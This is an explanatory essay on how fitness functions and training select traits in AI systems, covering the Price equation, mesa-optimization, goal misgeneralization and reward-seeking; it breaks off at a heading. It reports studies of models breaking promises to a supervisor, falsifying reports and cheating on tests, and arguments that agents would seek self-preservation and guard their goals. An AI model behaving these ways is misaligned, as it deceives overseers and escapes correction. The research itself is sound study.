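# How fitness functions shape the traits of AI systems, and whether selection favours intelligence

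## How selection by a fitness function changes traits

Developers write little of an AI system's behaviour by hand. They produce many candidate systems, or many small changes to one system, score the results and keep what scores well. The scoring rule is called the fitness function, a term from evolutionary biology, where an organism's fitness is its success in leaving descendants. In AI, the fitness function may be a short program that counts passed tests, the reward in a training run, or customers' preferences between two products. It is usually a proxy that developers measure in place of what they really want.

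A trait is any property of a system that can persist or grow stronger from one round to the next, such as a skill, a stylistic habit or a goal. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait change a candidate's chance of being selected. If a polite chatbot and a rude one earn the same score, there is no selection pressure on politeness, even if the developers wanted a polite chatbot.

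### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

The clearest example is the evolutionary algorithm, a program that applies Darwinian selection to engineering problems. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace the idea to the 1950s. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones, and repeats a cycle. It varies the candidates by mutation, which changes one candidate at random, or by crossover, which combines parts of two. It then scores them all with the fitness function and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks To Imitate Human Behaviour In Shinobi III* (2023) illustrates the cycle with four initially identical agents. They mutate at random, each receives a score on a task, and copies of the top two replace the bottom two.

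Selection in this cycle depends on a candidate's fitness score, not on its inner workings. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm has. The designer sets the selection pressure separately, in the step that decides which candidates stay. A common method is the tournament, in which the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and takes the best. Larger tournaments mean stronger pressure, because a candidate of median quality beats one random rival half the time but beats nine only about once in 500 tries. Strong pressure also reduces variety, and when candidates are nearly identical, selection has little effect.

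Some current systems run the same cycle. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs and uses a large language model (LLM) to write altered versions of the better ones. An evaluator then runs each program and gives it a numerical score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this evaluator the fitness function and reports results on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Its mutations differ greatly from the variation Darwin described, because the LLM makes sensible edits that follow the logic of the parent program and any advice from the human user. The variation is therefore biased in some direction before the evaluator scores anything.

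### Reinforcement learning and the choice among models

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse one widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers apply to LLMs on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is right, it gets a value of about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

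What competes here is a population of possible answers inside a single model, and each answer's share of that population is its probability. Biologists describe such competition with the replicator equation,

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$, $\dot p_i$ the rate at which that share changes, $f_i$ the type's fitness and $\bar f$ the average fitness. Types above the average grow and types below it shrink. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a theorem that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997: for certain simple learning rules, the replicator equation is exactly what remains as the learning steps shrink towards zero.

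Ordinary gradient training only approximates the replicator equation, and the difference affects which traits spread. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a model that mixes several behaviours. A raw internal score sets each behaviour's weight $w_i$, and training changes that score at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar R)$, where $r_i$ is the behaviour's reward and $\bar R$ is the average, so the effect is larger for behaviours that are already common. Two equally good answers keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but under the gradient rule the ratio shifts towards the more common one. Rad and colleagues show that in GRPO, whichever correct kind of answer was most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability. A kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

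They also show that training selects for answers that score highly, whether or not the score is right. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Because the difference, 0.6, is positive, training still eliminates wrong answers, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If the difference is zero, training doesn't push the model towards either correct or wrong answers. If it is negative, training makes the model steadily worse. The team saw the same reversal when they trained a small LLM on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Their analysis assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of fooling the checker, which is more favourable to training than a real checker with a specific flaw.

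A developer who trains five versions of a model and releases one is selecting, even though no model has reproduced. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave the example of students taking a course. If the chance of passing depends on IQ, the average IQ of those who pass differs from the average of those who enrolled, though no student's IQ has changed. According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), selection in this broad sense requires only a collection before, a collection after, a trait value for every member of both, and a record of which earlier member each later one came from. The five trained models and the one released meet these conditions.

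Still, AI development differs from natural selection in ways that loosely calling it "evolution" hides. Gradient training adjusts one set of numerical parameters rather than selecting among a population of models, and it calculates each step to raise the reward instead of relying on random mutation. Developers also alter models deliberately between versions, for instance by changing the training data because they dislike a trait. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) goes further and models AI systems that design their own successors. How useful biology is as a guide depends on how much of the change comes from selecting among existing variants and how much from altering them.

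### The Price equation

Price's paper introduced an equation that separates these two sources of change. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, it reads

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is a candidate's trait value and $w$ is its fitness, the number of copies or descendants it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next.

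The first term on the right is selection. The covariance of $w$ and $z$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term is transmission. It takes the difference $\Delta z$ in the trait between each candidate and its descendants, weights it by fitness and averages the result. This term includes changes from copying errors, retraining and deliberate redesign.

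Suppose half the candidates in a population have a trait and leave 1.2 copies each on average, while the other half lack it and leave 0.8. If $z$ is 1 for candidates with the trait and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.5. Fitness, $w$, averages 1.0. The average of $wz$ is half of 1.2, or 0.6, so the covariance of $w$ and $z$ is 0.6 − (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.1. If copies are faithful, the transmission term is zero, and the share with the trait rises from 50% to 60% in one generation.

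If one copy in ten loses the trait, the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the share rises only to 54%. If one copy in six loses it, the two terms cancel and the share stays at 50%, although selection is as strong as before. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes it as common in biology for selection to improve a trait while transmission degrades it. In AI, the transmission term can also be large and positive, because an engineer or an LLM may add a trait to every descendant at once.

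If copying is faithful and the fitnesses stay at 1.2 and 0.8, the share in the example rises to 69% in the second generation, 77% in the third and about 98% in the tenth. The Price equation describes only one step and does not imply that fitnesses stay constant. Critics, including the biologists Nowak and van Veelen, have called it a tautology that only looks like a model. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity but defends it as useful because it isolates exactly what selection contributes. That seems the right view for AI. The equation cannot predict what a training run will produce, but it shows that anyone who attributes a trait to selection has to demonstrate an association between the trait and the score.

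The Price equation also applies to gradient training. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, considers a population of parameter settings that cluster more and more tightly around their average. In the limit, the settings converge to one, and the statistical slope of fitness against each parameter becomes the gradient that training follows. Frank presents this as a shared mathematical structure and expressly not as an empirical hypothesis. The shared structure gives no reason to expect a trained network to end up with the traits of an evolved animal.

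### Traits that spread without being useful

The selection term is the same whether or not the trait causes the difference in fitness. Suppose the trait in the example does nothing, but exactly the same candidates have a second, useful trait. The useful trait alone accounts for the difference between 1.2 and 0.8, but the covariance between fitness and the useless trait is still 0.1, and the useless trait still goes from 50% to 60%. A trait that spreads this way is called a hitchhiking trait.

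A useless trait can spread even when it is only partly linked to a useful one. If 80% of the candidates with the useful trait also have the useless one, and 20% of the others have it, the covariance falls to 0.06 and the useless trait rises to 56%. A harmful trait can spread too. If the two traits always occur together, but the linked trait reduces fitness by 0.1, candidates with both leave 1.1 copies instead of 1.2, and the harmful trait's share still rises to about 58%.

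Programmers have long known that selection for a useful trait can also spread harmful ones. The Royal Road function, which *Learning to Generate Genotypes with Neural Networks* (2016) uses as a test problem, scores a 128-bit string divided into 16 blocks of eight bits. A block earns points only when all eight bits are right. The function's inventors meant it to be easy for evolutionary algorithms, which could combine finished blocks from different parents. But when a string completes a block, selection spreads copies of the whole string, including its wrong bits, and this slows the search.

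A passenger trait that lowers fitness starts to become less common once some candidate has the useful trait without it, and crossover can produce such a candidate. A passenger trait that doesn't lower fitness may persist indefinitely. Gradient training can also link traits, because a neural network stores many behaviours in the same parameters. A step that strengthens one behaviour can therefore change others that earned no reward.

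### Four ways a trait becomes common

A trait may turn up in most of the systems that a process produces because the scoring rewarded it, because it accompanied something else that the scoring rewarded, or by chance. For example, if two of four candidates with equal scores have a trait and two candidates are kept at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the survivors either both have the trait or both lack it. The trait then becomes universal or disappears in a single round. Such accidents mostly average out in a population of thousands, but they can decide the result when a company chooses among a handful of finished models. The Price equation does not separate chance from the effect of scoring, because $w$ counts the copies that a candidate actually left, whatever the reason.

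Finally, the trait may have been present from the start. If every candidate has it, it cannot covary with fitness, and selection among them did not produce it. This can happen in AI because developers commonly build many versions of a system on one base model. Eiben and Schoenauer describe planting known good solutions in the first population, and warn that no bias is better than a wrong one. A trait can also arise by more than one route. In GRPO, the winning kind of answer wins because the checker accepts it and because it started out more likely than the other acceptable ones.

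Experiments can distinguish these explanations, at least in small systems. Repeating the whole process helps to show which results are due to chance. Eiben and Schoenauer call the result of a single evolutionary run meaningless, and say that a typical analysis uses more than 15 runs. Inspecting the starting population shows which traits were already present. Removing a trait from a finished candidate and scoring it again shows whether the trait contributed to its score.

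The final score is a poor substitute for such tests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of systems similar to AlphaEvolve and built tools for replaying them with parts removed or constants changed. They point out that a better score can come from a new algorithm, from retuning an old one, from recombining ideas already present in the LLM, or from fitting the quirks of the evaluator. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On one programming-contest problem, the system ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

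The two most important questions about selection in AI systems are whether it favours intelligence and whether selecting for capability also favours safe dispositions. Intelligence here means the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments by learning, modelling and planning. Selection favours it when more intelligent candidates score higher despite the extra computation and time they use. Safe dispositions are standing tendencies such as honesty and restraint. A fitness function that counts only finished tasks does not reward honesty directly, so honesty will spread under it only if honest systems finish more tasks, or if honesty is correlated with another trait that helps systems finish them.

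## The view that selection fixes behaviour but leaves motives open

A fitness function scores only a system's behaviour. Two systems that behave identically for different reasons earn the same score, so selection favours neither. Supporters of this view conclude that a high score is weak evidence about a system's goals. The orthogonality thesis is the broader claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any terminal goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), whereas this view concerns only what a particular training process leaves undetermined.

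### Base objectives and learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the view its standard vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system represents internally. A chess program that compares possible moves fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

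Training is an optimizer too, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses is the base objective. In reinforcement learning this is generally the expected reward. If the resulting network also searches among possible actions, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the criterion it uses is its mesa-objective, or learned objective. They write the relationship as

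$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, the rule that turns situations into actions. Training looks for the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The learned objective affects the score only through the policy that it leads to. If two learned objectives lead to the same policy in training, the score is the same for both.

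The equations assume that the network finds the best policy for its own objective, which is an idealisation. Many networks may have no learned objective, only a large collection of habits that work. A weaker version of the argument still applies to them, because two collections of habits can produce the same behaviour on every training example and different behaviour elsewhere.

### Three robots with the same score

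In the paper's running example, a developer trains cleaning robots in rooms with ten dusty patches on the floor and scores each robot by how many patches are clean at the end. One robot's goal is clean floors, another's is to sweep dusty floors as many times as it can, and a third's is to collect dust in its bag. In the training rooms, the only dust is on the floor and the robots cannot put it back, so each robot cleans all ten patches. The covariance between goal and fitness in the Price equation is therefore zero.

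The developer now sells the robots to a household that has a potted plant and lets them empty their own bags.

| Goal | Score in training | Behaviour in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | 10 out of 10 | Cleans the floor and stops |
| Sweeping dusty floors | 10 out of 10 | Cleans the floor, scatters the dust and sweeps again |
| Dust in the bag | 10 out of 10 | Cleans the floor, then vacuums the soil out of the plant pot |

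A system's behaviour can change because it learns something, even if its surroundings stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a robot whose goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that it destroys the dirt it picks up. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

The developer could put plants in the training rooms, and the dust-collecting robot would lose points. Other motives are harder to tell apart. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with reward only for the light. An agent that aims at light and an agent that aims at button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn equal rewards. This is true even though the training environment contains evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, since the reward arrives ten seconds after the press.

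Researchers have produced this kind of failure in real networks. The standard example is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game where the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

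A modest amount of variety was therefore enough to fix the problem in CoinRun. The narrower the training, the more it leaves goals open, and developers can broaden it. But they have to think of which features to vary, such as the coin's position, and nobody has a complete list of the features that might need varying for a general-purpose system.

Selection can favour one goal over another even when both lead to the same actions, because some goals take less computation to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain would avoid the injury with much less computation. When computation is limited, an agent that pursues a good proxy can outscore one that pursues the base objective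 itself, because it has more computation left for planning. Selection therefore leaves open only those motives that produce equally good behaviour in training with the same amount of computation, and it may favour the wrong motive if that motive requires less.

### The argument from human evolution

People are the best-known example of motives differing from the selection criterion. To a first approximation, evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on genes through their own children and through relatives who share them. People ended up wanting food, sex, company and many other things, but hardly anyone cares how common their genes are. Contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues use the example as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it won't survive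 intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put more weight on this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that you don't get what you train for. Selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sweetness that people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire similarly unpredictable preferences, and they think that a sufficiently powerful AI acting on them would kill everyone. That conclusion requires an AI's preferences to diverge greatly from what it was trained for, and critics of the analogy with evolution mostly dispute that the divergence would be so large.

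In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be useful. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves safety techniques behind.) Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain that does its own learning. Assuming two updates a second and a generation of 20 years, Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. The signals that guide this learning, such as pain and pleasure, don't refer to genetic fitness, and evolution can't intervene when someone learns the wrong lesson. An AI developer would have to build such an arrangement deliberately, and Pope thinks it would be a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about capabilities.

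Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and deployed them in another, because people learn throughout their lives. A hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are therefore the products of two separate training runs. Comparing them shows how the same learning system turns out differently when it learns from different experience, not what happens when a finished system meets new conditions.

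This is a strong objection to forecasting from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that deep learning sets a network's parameters directly, while evolution has to work through DNA. But the objection doesn't affect the CoinRun result, in which a single trained agent met new conditions and went to the wrong place.

Another objection is that the analogy gets evolution wrong. Genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a target that evolution aims at. A dark wing and a love of children could have the same fitness. What selection favours also changes over time. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. On this account, selection gave people a mixture of desires that they still act on, including a desire for children. Societies without modern contraception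 limited their families by infanticide and neglect, so smaller families are not a complete break with the past. An AI trained on one constant criterion might then stick to it more reliably than people stick to reproduction.

Defenders of the analogy reply that a man could father hundreds of children by donating to a sperm bank while giving up almost nothing, and that he can work this out without needing an evolved instinct for it, yet very few men donate. They add that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy.

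Defenders of the argument also say that it never required evolution to have a single target. It requires only a desire that once reliably led to some result and that persists when it no longer does. Abstract desires are the most likely to fit this description because they don't prescribe particular actions. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but only recently could they lead anyone to eradicate smallpox. Critics reply that an ancient person would have understood and probably admired that project, so it is a poor example of values going wrong.

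Both sides accept that old desires can have new consequences, but they disagree about whether the human case shows that an AI's behaviour will depart catastrophically from what its developers wanted. The critics have the better argument, because we can't infer from a single species, produced by a very different process, how often or how far trained systems will diverge. Developers still face the risk of divergence even if fitness is a measure rather than a target. In CoinRun, the criterion was constant, but training rewarded running right as consistently as collecting coins.

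### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce agents that want reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish. Later the robot may discover that the button causes the reward, but thoughts about the button never helped it to earn reward, so training hasn't strengthened them. The robot also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead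 of clearing rubbish.

Turner accepts that training selects agents with high reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training also selects for reaching red things. Turner uses this example to argue that one particular wrong goal, reward for its own sake, has no special advantage. Hubinger and colleagues use almost the same example, with red doors in a maze, to show how a wrong goal can go unnoticed.

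The essay covers only "model-free" policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the environment to plan. These include GRPO, the LLM training method described above. Critics object that the systems worth worrying about will plan ahead, and that a system which chooses its plans by their predicted reward does optimise for reward. LLMs pose another problem for the essay because they have read about reward and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be there for training to strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original essay had missed this.

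Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a route its designers didn't intend, doesn't establish the system's motive. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem may be seeking reward, or it may have learned a shortcut.

### Whether counting possible goals shows anything

Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training data can't distinguish between many objectives, far more of those objectives are wrong than right. They conclude that most optimizers that score well will have the wrong objective.

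The same reasoning would wrongly predict that trained networks do badly on new data. Consider a network that has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs and now sees 20 new ones. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to label them, all consistent with perfect training results, and only one is completely right. If training picked at random from everything that fits the data, the network would have almost no chance of labelling all 20 correctly, yet trained networks routinely do well on new photographs. Training is strongly biased towards some functions, including simple ones.

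The chance that training produces the intended goal depends on how likely it is to arrive at each goal, not only on how many goals there are. If several goals earn the same score using the same resources, selection does not change their relative probabilities. Suppose there is one intended goal and 99 wrong ones. If all are equally likely, the intended goal has a 1% chance. If it is 50 times as likely as each wrong goal, its chance is 34%, and if it is 1,000 times as likely, 91%. Actual training can amplify these differences, as GRPO does among correct answers.

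Hubinger and colleagues have a better argument than the counting argument. They expect that in most cases several wrong objectives will be simpler than any right one, so a preference for simplicity would make a wrong objective more likely. CoinRun fits this, since running to the end of the level appears to have been easier to learn than looking for the coin. But the argument depends on which goals are easy for a particular network to learn, so it has to be made case by case. "Do what the user meant" may be a fairly simple goal for an LLM already trained on a great deal of human writing, but "do what the grader will accept" may be simple for it too.

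### Measuring reward-seeking

The possibility that models learn to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, is no longer purely theoretical. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a test for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In an example from the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

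Such examples are suggestive, but a model may respond to the grader without mentioning it, or recognise the set-up as a test and behave accordingly. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training it further on documents from an imaginary world in which the grader has a certain preference. An LLM wrote these documents, which included news articles, memos and academic papers. Each imaginary world used roughly 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. The documents described only what the grader rewards, and never how AI systems respond, so that the model could not simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

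If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, that doesn't by itself show that the model is trying to please the grader, because it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers ran into this problem in early experiments, when they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which EU law required a coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

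Their solution was to set the grader against another authority, either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and the other authority prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

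where $R$ is the rate of $f$, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. For most of their comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% didn't hide an effect.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but also lets them avoid faulting their method.

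The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap against each of the three rival authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

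The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern.

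The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make it less honest, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word. This is still worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depends on whether it expects to be graded for it.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one of the style choices, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models seem to have learned something broader than the cheats themselves. Other experiments have found that training on reward hacking can also lead to other kinds of bad behaviour.

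These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves motives completely open. Where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, a model that seeks reward has an advantage over one that pursues the developers' goal, so selection favours the wrong motive. Where the grader rewards only what the developers intended, the two motives earn equal scores. More varied training may not help here as it did in CoinRun, because a reward-seeking model adapts to whatever the grader rewards.

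These results don't refute Turner, however. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In the promise test, breaking the promise also finished the task, whereas Turner's reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the task undone.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers needed many attempts to get the method working, so a result of zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Differences between the documents might favour one authority over another, but the documents stayed the same across checkpoints, so this can't explain why the gap grew. The extra training may also have changed the models in other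 ways, and the team did not check broadly for this. More capable models might notice that a belief has been planted.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful next step would be to repeat the test on other developers' training runs, on longer tasks, and on finished models that have had safety training. If the grader gap grows in most runs, reinforcement learning has a predictable effect on motives. If it grows in some runs and shrinks in others that reach similar scores, the selection criterion constrains motives less than the o3 results suggest.

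A variation could help to show whether a model seeks reward as an end in itself or as a means. Researchers could lead the model to believe that the grader's verdict will no longer affect its training or future use. A model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal would then have no reason to continue, while one that values approval for its own sake would. Evidence from inside the network would also help, because Hubinger and colleagues define a learned objective as part of a system's internal structure. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

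Researchers could also test the dispute about counting by experiment, at least in small systems. They could train hundreds of networks from different random starting points until all reach the same score, then change the conditions and record which goal each network pursues. If the networks pursued many different goals, that would support Hubinger and colleagues. If nearly all pursued the same goal, the score would still not have determined it, but developers could find out in advance which goal their training tends to produce.

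## The view that selection favours intelligence itself

When several motives earn the same score in training, selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. Some writers argue that longer competition can still separate them, because certain motives make a system better at growing, adapting and defeating rivals. They expect the pursuit of intelligence to win out over other motives.

Discussions of this view often conflate two claims. The first is that intelligence helps a system succeed under almost any criterion that it can satisfy only by coping with a varied world. The second is that, under competition, minds that value intelligence for its own sake outlast minds with some other fixed goal. The first claim could easily be true without the second.

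### Intelligence as a means

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, planning and the other abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, travel to beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not guarantee how much experience an agent would need.

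Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by asking what any planning agent would want. They argued that agents with very different terminal goals would share many instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, lists self-preservation, better thinking, creativity, resources and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping the same terminal goal as one's mind grows. For example, an agent whose terminal goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it keeps running, thinks well, controls plenty of steel and keeps that goal.

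These arguments are persuasive for rich criteria, but they don't extend to every fitness function. A program scored on sorting lists of ten numbers gains nothing from understanding tides, and would waste computation on it. The claim about means also doesn't cover terminal goals. The pebble collector becomes clever but may still want pebbles, and if Omohundro and Bostrom are right about goal-content integrity, it will use its cleverness to preserve that goal.

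### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of Bostrom's thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only that highly intelligent agents with almost any terminal goal could exist. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. The thesis excludes goals that nobody could achieve even for money, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

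Under the strong form, such an agent also needn't be complicated, inefficient or unaware of its own nature. The goal of making paperclips would add no difficulty beyond the practical problem of making them.

Both forms concern which designs could exist, not which ones training or competition will produce. Defenders of the thesis therefore answer selection arguments by saying, correctly, that nobody claimed all goals were equally likely to win a competition. But Yudkowsky also says it would count against the thesis if an agent had special difficulty in making sure it kept wanting paperclips, or in designing successors that wanted them. A selection argument can succeed here if such difficulties exist and are greater for a goal like paperclips than for the goal of intelligence.

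### From means to ends

The philosopher Nick Land argues that under selection, the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists become ends in themselves rather than means to some arbitrary end. Land also argues that a system can become highly intelligent only if something drives it to think, and that this drive won't stay subordinate to a fixed command. As evidence, Land points out that large brains appeared very late in the history of life, which suggests that thinking brains are very hard for genes to control. This is weak evidence, because brains use a lot of energy and most species may gain too little from a bigger one to make up for it.

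Berglas gives a simpler argument for a different conclusion, that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist. Suppose several superintelligent AI systems make paperclips, and an error removes that goal from one of them. That system no longer uses resources to make paperclips, so it becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but never rights itself after falling.

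This view confuses what selection favours with what a system wants. People throw away toasters that don't work, but that doesn't give toasters a desire to exist. Survival is also not the same as intelligence, since bacteria have survived for billions of years.

The example does show how a small disadvantage could matter. Suppose one system in a thousand has dropped the paperclip goal and grows 1% more than the others in each round, and every system copies itself faithfully. Its descendants make up half the population after about 700 rounds. If the advantage is one part in a million, this takes about seven million rounds, and with no advantage they never reach half. The argument therefore depends on how much a fixed goal slows a system's growth and how long the competition lasts.

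### The 2026 essay

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) develops Land's argument in the most detail. Its author accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. What the author rejects is the expectation that a system which repeatedly reflects on itself and improves itself will stay bound to some narrow goal that it picked up in training. The argument has four premises:

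1. Forecasts should be about the minds that training and competition are likely to produce, not all the minds that are possible.
2. A narrow fixed goal has a running cost, which grows as the agent's understanding of the world changes.
3. Intelligence is useful in every niche, so agents that pursue it directly beat agents with narrower aims.
4. Competition lasts long enough for these differences to decide the outcome.

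The author concludes that the winners will direct more and more of their behaviour towards becoming more intelligent.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about likely minds. The author uses it to argue against predictions of catastrophe, claiming that they require a very capable AI to keep a stupid goal. But a catastrophe requires only a goal that leaves no room for people, and the pursuit of ever more intelligence could be such a goal. The author doesn't deny this or promise a good outcome for humans, and thinks that a real superintelligence might be dangerous and indifferent to whether people survive.

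### The running cost of a fixed goal

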